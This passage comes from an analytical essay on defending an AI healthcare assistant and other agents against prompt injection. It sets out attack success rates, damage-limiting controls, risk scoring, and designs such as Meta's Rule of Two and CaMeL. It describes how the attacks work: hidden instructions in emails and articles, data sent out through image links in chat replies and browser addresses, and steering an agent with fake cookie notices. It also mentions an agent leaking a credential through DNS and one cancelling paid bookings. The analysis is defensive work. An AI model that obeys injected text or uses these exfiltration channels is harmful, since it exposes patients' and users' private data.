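The number of attempts matters as much as the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some targets resist attack however often the attacker tries, while others fail within a few attempts.

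Attack success rates also depend on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in the graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct injections in chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The most relevant rate for a hospital is therefore one measured in a setting like its own, where the assistant reads articles and messages from outside.

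In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that none of the models was immune. Some newer models now resist almost all the attacks from the competition. To find out whether that meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 new scenarios for *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* and ran an automated attacker on each, with up to 320 queries.

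Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most robust model in the test, resisted the attacker in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% with the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% at 150 queries and in 10% with the full budget. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only 1% with the full budget.

The attacker's strength made a large difference. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 queries. Its resistance rate dropped to 87% only when Argon itself was the attacker. A success rate can therefore go out of date even if the defence stays the same, because better models are also better attackers.

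Two features of the test probably make real systems look weaker than they are. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker only had to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. A model might make that call but still refuse to leak a patient's record. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals on purpose, to test whether a model obeys injected text separately from whether it knows what is dangerous, and they point out that harmless steps can be harmful when combined. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

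### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

Trained models and detectors are probabilistic defences. They make an attack less likely to succeed, but nobody can list in advance the inputs that will get past them. Deterministic checks, such as allowlists, sequence checks and signature checks, apply fixed rules and always give the same result for the same input. If a rule forbids the question-answering workflow from changing a prescription, no wording of the prompt can alter that rule, though an attacker may still find a software fault or a route the rule doesn't cover.

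Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack meant to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence by Progent. The average covers only three applications, and in one of them no attack succeeded even without protection. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and they acknowledge that their results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed. Their evidence fits the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat than detectors but falls well short of proving it.

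Progent isn't entirely deterministic either. A language model writes its permissions and can extend them during a task, so an attacker may be able to influence the rules even though the check itself is fixed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Fixed rules are hardest to write when an action has to depend on untrusted text. If a doctor asks the assistant to read a referral letter and book the tests listed in it, the choice of tests legitimately depends on the letter. A rule that stops letters from triggering tests would make the feature useless, and a rule that lets them do so gives an attacker the same power as the referring doctor.

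A check on actions also can't prevent harm caused by the answer itself. For example, the assistant could read a tampered article and tell a doctor the wrong dose while performing only allowlisted tasks in the right order. The doctor may then prescribe that dose.

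## Controls that limit the damage

A damage-limiting control reduces the harm done by an attack that succeeds. We can identify one by assuming that the exploit has worked and comparing the losses with and without the control. For example, an attacker who hijacks a nurse's session with the healthcare assistant may get 200,000 records if the session can open every record in the hospital, but only 30 if it is limited to the patients on her ward. The restriction reduces the loss without keeping the attacker out or making the hijacking harder.

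The analyst has to decide when an attack counts as successful. For prompt injection, a convenient point is when the model follows the attacker's instruction, because the rest of the system can still limit what happens next. An analyst who counts the attack as successful only once records have left the hospital would class some of the controls below as exploit hardening.

### How these controls work

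Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate their definition of this class with narrower access to data. In the healthcare assistant, the healthcare platform could check which patient a session concerns and return only that patient's records. The platform has to do this itself because an injected instruction can override a prompt telling the model to look up only one patient, but it can't change what the platform returns.

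*Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes three ways to set an agent's rights. The agent can have the same rights as the user it serves, which is simple, but users can often do far more than the agent needs to. It can have only the rights its task requires, so an agent that summarises emails can read them but not send any. Or the system can grant rights one step at a time and tighten them as soon as untrusted text enters the workflow.

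David C recommends a similar rule, which he takes from an online discussion between two software developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, while the assistant reads a referral letter from another hospital, it couldn't prescribe drugs in this hospital's system unless the letter's author was allowed to.

A read-only role is a database account that can read data but not change it. An injected prompt may cause the model to try to delete a patient's allergy record, but the database will reject the command. This protects integrity but not confidentiality, since the account can still read everything it could before.

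Restricting outbound channels protects confidentiality by keeping stolen records from reaching the attacker. The operator can limit whom the agent may email, cut off its network access, or remove web links from its answers. These controls don't help if the attacker is the logged-in user, who receives the agent's answers directly.

Usage caps limit how many requests or tool calls one session can make, or how much computing power it can use. If an attacker makes the assistant's tools call one another in an endless loop, a cap of 50 calls stops the loop. A cap on the number of records per hour similarly limits how quickly data can leak.

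Finally, the operator can make actions reversible. The assistant could save each prescription as a draft, or the database could keep old versions of every record. Databases can also treat a change as provisional and cancel it unless someone commits it. But undoing an action helps only until someone relies on it. The hospital can restore a deleted allergy entry, but it can't take back a dose the patient has swallowed or a record the attacker has copied.

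### Detection and response

Nagaraja and Bahsi leave detection and response out of their exploitability score. Logs, audits and alerts about unusual behaviour don't increase the effort an attacker needs to succeed once, so they don't change any of the four CVSS factors. Nagaraja and Bahsi say these measures still reduce overall risk, because staff who notice an attack sooner can shorten the attacker's time in the system and reduce the loss.

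The benefit of an alert depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If a hijacked session copies 200 records an hour, the attacker has 14,400 records if staff notice after three days, but only 200 if an alert leads staff to end the session after an hour. A wrong dose does its harm all at once, so an alert that arrives after the nurse has given the drug can only help doctors treat the consequences.

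An alert limits damage only if it leads to a response. According to OWASP, an automatic response such as stopping the task can reduce the harm to zero if the system detects the attack with enough confidence. Slower responses include suspending an account, disabling a tool and restoring an earlier version of the data. OWASP advises operators to contain an agent from outside, without relying on its cooperation, for example by revoking its credentials, because a compromised agent can keep acting while investigators are still sorting through alerts.

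Automatic responses can also do harm. If a false alarm shuts down the assistant in an emergency department, the doctors lose access just as they would in an attack. The hospital therefore has to choose between a system that sometimes shuts down unnecessarily and one that waits for a person to respond while the attack continues.

Logs can limit harm that has already begun to spread. OWASP recommends recording which retrieved passages went into each prompt and who added each document to the collection. If the hospital discovers a doctored article, it could use these logs to find and warn every doctor whose prompt included text from it.

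Monitoring can also prevent an attack from succeeding if the attacker needs several attempts. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the hospital blocks an attacker after the fifth failure, an attack that needs fifty attempts will fail. Nagaraja and Bahsi's score therefore understates the value of monitoring against such attackers, although they are right that it doesn't make any single attempt harder.

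### The calculation missing from the paper

Nagaraja and Bahsi name damage limitation as a class of control, but they don't count its effect in their scores. They hold the impact ratings fixed when comparing controls, and they attach controls only to preconditions and execution steps, not to the goal, where they count the impact. If the hospital cut the number of records a session can open from 200,000 to 30, no score would change.

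They don't calculate this result, but it follows from their formulas. On the path for leaking patient records, exploitability is 3.89 and the confidentiality impact is high (0.56), so the base score is 7.5. If narrower access reduces the confidentiality impact to low (0.22), the impact score is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and adding 3.89 gives a base score of 5.3.

Hardening all five preconditions of the prompt-injection path (scenario S2) also gives 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi calculated S2 for interference with treatment, but they use the same exploitability scores for prompt injection on the leakage path, so the two results are comparable:

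| Controls on the leakage path | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Narrower data access | 3.89 | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 3.60 | 5.3 |
| Both | 1.62 | 1.41 | 3.1 |

Using both lowers the path's severity to Low. Limiting the damage adds to S2 because CVSS scores impact separately, whereas guardrails on the execution step add nothing to it under the minimum rule.

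Narrower access also limits the damage whichever route the attacker takes. If the analyst scores indirect injection as a separate path, S2 leaves its score at 6.5, but low impact would reduce it to 4.3.

The hospital may not earn the low rating, however, because FIRST's definition of a low loss of confidentiality requires that the disclosure cause no direct, serious harm. Leaking even one record could cause such harm if it revealed a patient's HIV status. The scale is also too coarse to show many real improvements. Cutting a possible leak from 200,000 records to 2,000 prevents 99% of the loss, but an analyst could reasonably rate both leaks as high.

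A more basic reason to be careful with the tie at 5.3 is that CVSS adds impact to exploitability, whereas risk is usually the product of likelihood and impact. Because CVSS adds them, lowering the impact from high to low takes about 2.2 points off the score however hard the attack is. The easiest path falls from 7.5 to 5.3, and the hardest one that CVSS can describe falls from 3.8 to 1.6. The hospital would get the same credit for limiting damage from an attack that almost nobody could carry out as for the easiest one.

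In their workshop paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Reducing the impact from 5 to 2 then takes 12 points off a risk with a likelihood of 4, but only 3 points off a risk with a likelihood of 1. Multiplying suits damage limitation much better, since the control is worth most where attacks are likely to succeed. The CVSS calculation shows that the method leaves out a large effect, but it can't establish that narrower access is worth the same as five hardened preconditions.

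### Ratings for a personal agent

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, assessed several of these controls on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. MATRA is their method for rating the risks of a particular AI system. The analyst first lists the system's assets and asks the owner how bad losing each would be, then builds an attack tree for each serious outcome.

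The analyst then rates the likelihood of each attack step as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the controls in place. As in Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees, the easiest step sets the likelihood when the attacker needs only one of several, and the hardest sets it when the attacker needs them all. Risk is likelihood times impact, each scored from 1 to 3, so the maximum is 9.

In the example, a developer runs a small online booking service alone and gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent also reads and answers customers' emails, and it can query the live database that holds all the bookings and invoices. Van hamme and colleagues identify nine harmful outcomes and rate eight of them as high impact. They work through three in detail:

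| Harm | Cause | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer data | Malicious customer | None | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox without network access | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox, email allowlist and output sanitising | Low | 3 |
| Disruption of the booking service | Competitor | None | High | 9 |
| | | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
| Corrupted booking records | Accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
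| | | Read-only database role | Low | 3 |

In the leak, a customer sends a support email with an attachment containing hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and send them out. The agent can read the attachment and follow the instructions in a single turn, which leaves little time for anyone to respond to an alert.

The sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, has no network access, so the agent can't send the records with a command-line program. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can email them. The agent can also put the records in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the records to whoever runs the server at that address. Because these two channels remain open, the risk stays at 9.

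The email allowlist restricts who can receive the agent's emails, and output sanitising removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data. Van hamme and colleagues estimate that these controls reduce the likelihood of a leak to low and the risk to 3. The likelihood of the injection stays high because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

The impact is high in every row, so MATRA, like Nagaraja and Bahsi's method, doesn't record a smaller loss. Controls instead lower the likelihood rating, which here covers the likelihood of the harm, not just of the injection. This works for a control that stops a leak altogether, but a control that reduced the leak from all customers' data to one customer's would need a new impact rating.

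The competitor's attack also starts with hidden text, on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The text makes the agent run a database query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that is ten billion pairs, enough to stop the service for everyone. The developer can set a time limit for queries, reject those estimated to use too many resources, and limit the number of connections. A sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent needs the database to do its work.

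In the third case, nobody attacks the system. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The command cancels paid bookings too, customers receive false notices, and the payment software tries to issue refunds. If the agent had a read-only role, the database would reject the command. The same control would stop an attacker from corrupting the records, so the hospital could use damage limitation against both attacks and accidents that have no execution step.

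These figures are expert ratings, and nobody measured how often the attacks worked. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose coarse scales to limit the effect of subjective judgement. They add that an analyst can miss attacks, and that counting only the easiest path may understate the risk when several moderate paths exist.

The leak's rating may not hold, because under MATRA's rules its likelihood falls to low only if getting the data out takes at least moderate skill. If it takes little skill, the same controls leave the likelihood at moderate and the risk at 6. Van hamme and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message, so 6 may be the better rating.

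### The argument for limiting damage first

Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the most effective way to reduce risk is to limit what injected instructions can achieve. OWASP and David C give similar advice. Their shared argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Defences that act on the model or its input can therefore make injections rarer, but can't eliminate them.
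3. After a successful injection, the attacker can do whatever the system allows the model to do.
4. Designers can limit what the system allows with fixed rules that don't depend on the model's judgement.

From these premises it is supposed to follow that designers should expect some injections to succeed and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

The claim about instructions and data is based on how a model receives both, as one stream of text. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". This describes current models well, though a different design might not have the same weakness.

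David C writes that injection may never be fully mitigated. Van hamme and colleagues go further and state that defences cannot eliminate it, citing Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. That is strong evidence about those twelve, but it doesn't prove that every future defence will fail. Still, no available defence comes with a guarantee, which is reason enough for a hospital buying an assistant today to limit the damage an attack could do.

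The claim about what an attacker can do gives the designer something definite to examine. David C advises assuming that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the model's tools allows. The hospital can list those tools without knowing how an attacker would word the injection.

Fixed rules are the best-supported part of the argument because no prompt can change them, but they can still fail if someone sets them up badly. In the OpenClaw example, the agent's workspace also contains a file with the password for the live database. If that password belongs to an account with full rights, the agent could use it to get around its read-only role.

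Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that damage limitation should come first. Login systems are imperfect too, but hospitals still install them before considering what an intruder could do. If risk is likelihood times impact, halving the chance of a successful injection reduces risk as much as halving the loss. Which to do first depends on how much each costs and how much it reduces risk.

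The better reason to start with damage limitation is that its effect is easier to predict. A success rate measured against test attackers can rise when better attackers appear, while a limit of 30 records still applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This matters most when the possible loss is very large, because a small error in the estimated success rate could then be disastrous.

Permissions are also easier to set before other software depends on them. David C recalls that many websites adopted SQL databases without protecting them against SQL injection, and that better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears the same will happen with language models.

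None of these sources suggests giving up the other controls. OWASP describes seven layers of protection against prompt injection. The first two are the model's training and the filtering of its input and output. OWASP considers the other five, which include human approval and restricted rights, ways to contain the damage, and says that no layer is sufficient by itself.

### Leftover channels and lost usefulness

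An attacker needs only one outbound channel, just as they need only one route into the prompt channel, so closing one achieves little while another is open. The OpenClaw sandbox is a clear example. Outbound channels may also be harder to list than those routes, since few designers would think of an image in a chat message as a way to send data.

The remaining controls in that example may not block every way of leaking data either. OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the sandbox, and the agent could use it to open a web address that contains customer data. Neither an email allowlist nor sanitising chat messages obviously prevents this. The allowlist has another weakness that Van hamme and colleagues don't discuss. The attacker is a customer, and the agent's job is to answer customers. If the allowlist includes the attacker's address, the agent can put other people's records in an ordinary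 reply.

Limiting the agent to the records of the customer it is answering would be a better control. The attacker would then receive only their own data, whichever channel the agent used. Similarly, the maintenance agent that copied a secret credential into a public DNS record used a channel it needed for its work, so keeping the secret out of its reach would have been safer than trying to block every outgoing channel.

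Narrower rights also make a system less useful. A read-only role stops the agent from cancelling paid bookings by mistake, but it also stops the agent from cancelling the unpaid ones that the developer wanted cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that the agent prepare the change and a person confirm it before the database commits it. The developer keeps the feature but has to notice that the word "unpaid" is missing from a database command.

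People get worse at reviewing an agent's actions as the number of requests grows. OWASP warns that reviewers quickly tire of approving actions when most are harmless, and that they may lack the expertise to judge them. It recommends requiring approval only for selected critical actions. Restricting an agent to the rights its task needs is also difficult, because operators don't always know the task in advance. They may then grant enough rights for the most demanding task, and the agent will have them during all the others.

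David C's rule about privileges has the same drawback. If the assistant has only the rights of a letter's author while it reads the letter, it can't book the tests the letter requests. A doctor would have to book them, which is safer but removes much of the reason for having the assistant.

### Harm that permissions can't contain

The most serious objection for the healthcare assistant is that neither permissions nor checks on its actions stop it from giving harmful advice, such as recommending penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

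The ratings in Nagaraja and Bahsi's workshop paper suggest that such cases are the assistant's main risks to treatment. They rate four:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Mixing up two patients' information | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Permissions can help most with the two lower risks. The system can refuse to start a procedure without approval, and it can keep each patient's data in a separate session. The two highest risks come from what the assistant tells people, and giving it fewer rights wouldn't make a wrong diagnosis any less dangerous. Narrower data access can therefore lower the score for leaked records from 7.5 to 5.3, but it doesn't justify a lower impact rating for misdiagnosis.

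Other controls can limit this kind of harm, but they have to act on the advice or on the person who receives it. Pharmacy software can compare every prescription with the patient's allergies and a maximum dose, whether the assistant or the doctor suggested it. It would catch the penicillin and a dose ten times too high, but not a plausible drug for the wrong illness. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the patient's test results, provided that the doctor doesn't simply trust the assistant.

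The hospital could also limit which questions the assistant answers. A false answer about an appointment letter can do much less harm than a false stroke diagnosis. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after all the controls, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

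## Controls that fit more than one class, and other ways of sorting them

Nagaraja and Bahsi score role restrictions as a way to block a malicious user, but they give narrower access to data as an example of a control that limits damage. In the healthcare assistant, a single permission setting could do both. The definitions don't tell an analyst which class to put that setting in, so the sorting needs a rule for controls that fit both.

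### A rule for placing a control

First name the path, including the attacker's starting position and the goal. Then ask which part of that path the control changes:

- Does the control make it harder for the attacker to reach the attack surface? If so, it blocks access.
- Suppose the attacker is already there. Does the control make the execution step less likely to work? If so, it hardens the exploit.
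- Suppose the execution step has worked. Does the control reduce the harm? If so, it limits damage.

A control that gets more than one yes belongs in more than one class on that path. The questions match the factors in a simple estimate of loss:

Expected loss = P(reach) × P(success, given reach) × average loss, given success

Each class lowers one factor. A control that lowers none of them does nothing on that path, however useful it may be on another.

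### Least privilege

Suppose the hospital limits every nurse's account to the patients on her ward. A malicious nurse who wants to change the prescription of a patient on another ward can't reach it from her account, so the limit blocks access. An outsider who hijacks her session to copy records gets only those from her ward, so in this attack the same limit reduces the damage.

This difference comes from the attackers' goals, not from whether they are insiders or outsiders. If the two attackers swap goals, the classes swap too, because the outsider can't reach the prescription and the nurse can copy only her own ward's records. The limit can make a leak smaller even when it fails to stop it, whereas a change to one particular prescription either happens or doesn't. If the nurse wants to change the prescription of a patient on her own ward, the limit has no effect.

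### Rate limits

Nagaraja and Bahsi list a missing rate limit as a precondition for both extracting training data and flooding the assistant with requests. Against flooding, a rate limit is an exploit-hardening control, because a flooder who runs into a limit of 20 prompts a minute has already reached the text box, and the limit makes the flooding harder. Read literally, their list would make it an access-blocking control on both paths.

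If a hijacked session copies one record per request, a rate limit slows the leak, which reduces the damage. In an extraction attack, the limit can act mainly on either execution or impact. If an attacker needs 10,000 queries to recover the one record they want, a limit of 100 queries a day makes the attack take 100 days, which hardens the execution step. If every hundredth query yields another patient's record, the same limit mainly reduces the daily loss.

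A limit can also help the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models small agents mathematically and checks the proofs by computer. It compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. A disclosure counts as a leak only if the attacker could not have obtained the same information from the reference agent.

One of these agents is allowed to send only one message per run. It plans to reply to a meeting request with the user's calendar, but the attacker emails it an instruction to send a private reset code. If the agent obeys before sending its own reply, the attacker gets the code and the agent reaches its limit. The limit has then failed to stop the leak, and has also caused a loss of availability by blocking the planned reply.

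In another version, the agent sends the calendar before it reads any untrusted email. This uses up the allowance, so every injected attempt to send a message fails. The limit is the same in both versions, so the order of the steps decides whether it protects the user. Dongol's proofs cover only leaks by agents with a fixed plan, but the hospital could order steps this way for any allowance that legitimate and injected actions share.

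### Human approval

Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores count human approval as exploit hardening, although it stops an action after an injection has misled the model. This placement is right for the attack goal they score, interfering with treatment, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction has not yet harmed anyone, and the execution step includes what the system does next. If the path ended when the model followed the instruction, approval would come after the attack had succeeded and would count as limiting the damage.

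What the person approves matters at least as much as the control's class. Dongol compares two designs in which a user, Alice, must approve outgoing messages. In the first, her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. If the agent obeys an injected instruction after she approves her reply but before the reply is sent, it can send her private data instead. That message also uses up her approval, so her reply never goes out.

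This kind of approval adds a precondition to the attack, because the attacker needs a recent approval. But Alice supplies one every time she does her normal work, so the precondition is a weak obstacle.

In the second design, the system allows a message only if it exactly matches the one Alice approved. Dongol proves that injected messages then leak nothing to an attacker who sees the messages but not their timing, provided the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. An attacker who can also time the messages may learn whether a secret is identical to Alice's reply, because the reply is sent one step early when the two match. Likewise, a hospital's approval screen should tie the doctor's approval to a specific patient, drug and dose, rather than give the assistant general permission to prescribe.

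### Sandboxes and where the path ends

A sandbox's class depends on where the attack path ends. A sandbox without network access limits the damage if the attack counts as successful once the agent obeys the attacker, but it hardens the execution step if the attack counts as successful only when data leaves the hospital.

An invented example shows what changes when a control is labeled differently. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 50% chance of reaching an agent, which then follows it 40% of the time. An agent that follows it sends out 1,000 records 90% of the time without a sandbox and 10% of the time with one.

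| The path ends when | Chance of success, given reach | Average loss, given success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys | 40% → 40% | 900 → 100 records | 180 → 20 records |
| Records leave the hospital | 36% → 4% | 1,000 → 1,000 records | 180 → 20 records |

The expected loss is the same under either label because the sandbox does the same thing, but a CVSS-based score can change. If the analyst treats the sandbox as exploit hardening and raises the attack complexity to high, a leakage path that started at 7.5 falls to 5.9. If the analyst treats it as damage limitation, the score stays at 7.5, because Nagaraja and Bahsi hold impact fixed when they compare controls.

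A team could therefore improve its rating only by moving the end of the path. To prevent this, the analyst should set the goal before choosing controls and keep it the same when comparing them. The control must also cover the route in question, unlike the OpenClaw sandbox, which left the email tool outside.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for agents that might meet prompt injections. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

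- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session's context doesn't include the text the model read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property breaks the attack, and on this path each removal falls into a different class:

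| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from trusted senders | The hidden instruction never reaches the model | Access-blocking |
| B | It has no access to private data | The model may obey but has nothing valuable to send | Damage-limiting |
| C | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The model may obey but can't complete the theft | Exploit-hardening |

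Meta did not define these classes, but its rule matches them closely because it follows a single kind of attack from input to data to action. The comparison also shows that the rule requires little, since a design can satisfy it with controls in only one class. Meta calls the rule a supplement to principles such as least privilege and recommends several layers of defence.

The match doesn't hold on other paths. A healthcare assistant that reads outside articles and patient records but can't act or send anything has only properties A and B. It satisfies the rule, yet a doctored article can still make it recommend a dangerous dose. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which is one of the main dangers this assistant poses to patients.

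The combination of A and C is also open to objection. In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison, a software developer whose "lethal trifecta" of risky agent properties helped inspire the rule, wrote that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. For instance, an appointment assistant with no access to records could fill a clinic's calendar with false bookings. Someone might reply that the calendar is a sensitive system, which gives the assistant property B, but then the rule's protection depends on what the designer thought to classify as sensitive.

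Designers often restrict how a property is used rather than remove it. Meta describes a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private information. It can make bookings only after the user confirms them, and it can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself. The address restriction is a fixed rule, whereas the confirmation depends on the user. Meta says that following its framework reduces the severity of risks deterministically, but also warns that a user may confirm without looking.

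An agent may change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. The change has to be one-way. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent leaks data after it regains the ability to send messages while an old malicious email is still in its context.

Dongol also describes an agent that reads an untrusted email, gives up its messaging tool, and then reads a secret. This protects the secret, but the agent can leak anything private that was in its memory from the start. Meta's switch is therefore safe only if the agent holds nothing private while it browses.

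### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two language models and ordinary software. Willison had earlier suggested using two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL as taking this idea further by having the first model write a program.

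Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to send a patient's latest blood results to the family doctor named in a referral letter. A system of this kind would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the doctor's request but not the letter. It writes a program that opens the letter, has the other model find the email address, fetches the results and sends them to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
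3. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns an address. It has no tools. The program stores the address as a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to values, for example to mark the blood results as private. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to an address outside the hospital's directory.

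This design falls into all three classes. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to forward every patient's record, the instruction never reaches the privileged model, so it can't add a line to the program. For that model, the design blocks access. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it can't call a tool, which limits the damage. If the attacker's goal is to get records out, the policy check hardens the execution step.

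*L3M* (2026) describes a narrower version for an agent that sorts bug reports. A separate model with no files and no network access reads the report's web page and outputs whether the page describes a particular kind of fault. A program turns the output into "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats anything unexpected as "unclear". A malicious page can hijack this model, but it can change only which of the three words reaches the main agent, which gives an attacker far fewer options than an email address would.

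*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains what remains by separating control flow from data flow. Control flow is the sequence of actions and the conditions for taking them, and the privileged model fixes it in advance. Data flow is the movement of values through those actions. An attacker who writes their own address in the referral letter doesn't need to add a step. The program runs as planned and sends them the blood results, unless the policy check stops it.

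An attacker may still be able to change a message's content when its recipient is fixed. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Malicious text in the calendar can't redirect the email, but it can rewrite the message.

The policy check has its own weaknesses. Dongol models a two-model agent with tags like CaMeL's and proves it secure however the quarantined model behaves. The proof holds only because the check also refuses the honest reply. In another example, the program sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is private, so the message passes the check. But if the answer depends on the user's private notes, the recipient learns something about them. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

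Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a screen, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents, and their plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers left out data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

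Foerster and colleagues then attacked the data flow by hiding a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker only chooses among branches that the plan already contains.

*Agent libOS* (2026) instead checks permissions and data flows when the agent tries to use a resource. It doesn't require a trusted plan, so it doesn't claim to stop untrusted text from redirecting the agent. Both CaMeL and *Agent libOS* can help on a path that ends when records leave the hospital, but only CaMeL's separation makes the attack harder on a path that ends when the agent follows an outsider's instruction.

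### The class describes a control on a path

A control's class therefore depends on the attack path. An entry such as "sandbox: damage-limiting" is incomplete because it omits the path, and one control may need several entries.

The classes still aren't arbitrary, because the three questions usually have definite answers once the analyst has fixed the starting position, the attack surface and the goal. Some controls also change class less often than others. A hardware login key, for example, blocks access on almost every path where it has any effect. The exception is a system that requires the key again before a dangerous action, where the key hardens the execution step.

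The path should also state what the attacker can observe. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected instruction makes the agent request a tool that the user may or may not have enabled. The monitor's refusal prevents the action but reveals the user's private setting if the attacker can see the error message.

A control listed in all three classes is still one control. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, keeps untrusted values away from the privileged model and also enforces the policies, so a software fault in it may cause several protections to fail together. A hospital that wants independent layers should therefore count the components that would have to fail for an attack to succeed, rather than the classes its controls cover.

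### Other sortings applied to one attack

Security and safety specialists have long sorted controls in other ways, which we can compare using one attack on the healthcare assistant. An outsider edits a public medical article, adding a hidden instruction to look up patient records and email them to an outside address. A doctor asks an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves the article. The attack succeeds when the records reach the outsider.

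The table places seven measures in five schemes. For the bow-tie diagram, the central event is the moment when the assistant obeys the instruction.

| Measure | Part of the path | Preventive, detective or corrective | Kill-chain action | Side of the bow-tie | Adaptation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting attackers | None | Preventive | None | Before | Avoidance |
| Retrieving only approved articles | Access-blocking | Preventive | Deny | Before | Defence |
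| Filtering out hidden instructions | Exploit-hardening | Preventive | Disrupt | Before | Defence |
| Emailing only listed addresses | Exploit-hardening | Preventive | Deny | After | Defence |
| Opening one patient's record per session | Damage-limiting | Preventive | Degrade | After | Defence |
| A decoy record that triggers an alert | Damage-limiting if staff respond | Detective | Deceive and detect | After | Defence if staff respond |
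| Warning patients about fraud | Damage-limiting | Corrective | None | After | Remedy |

#### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

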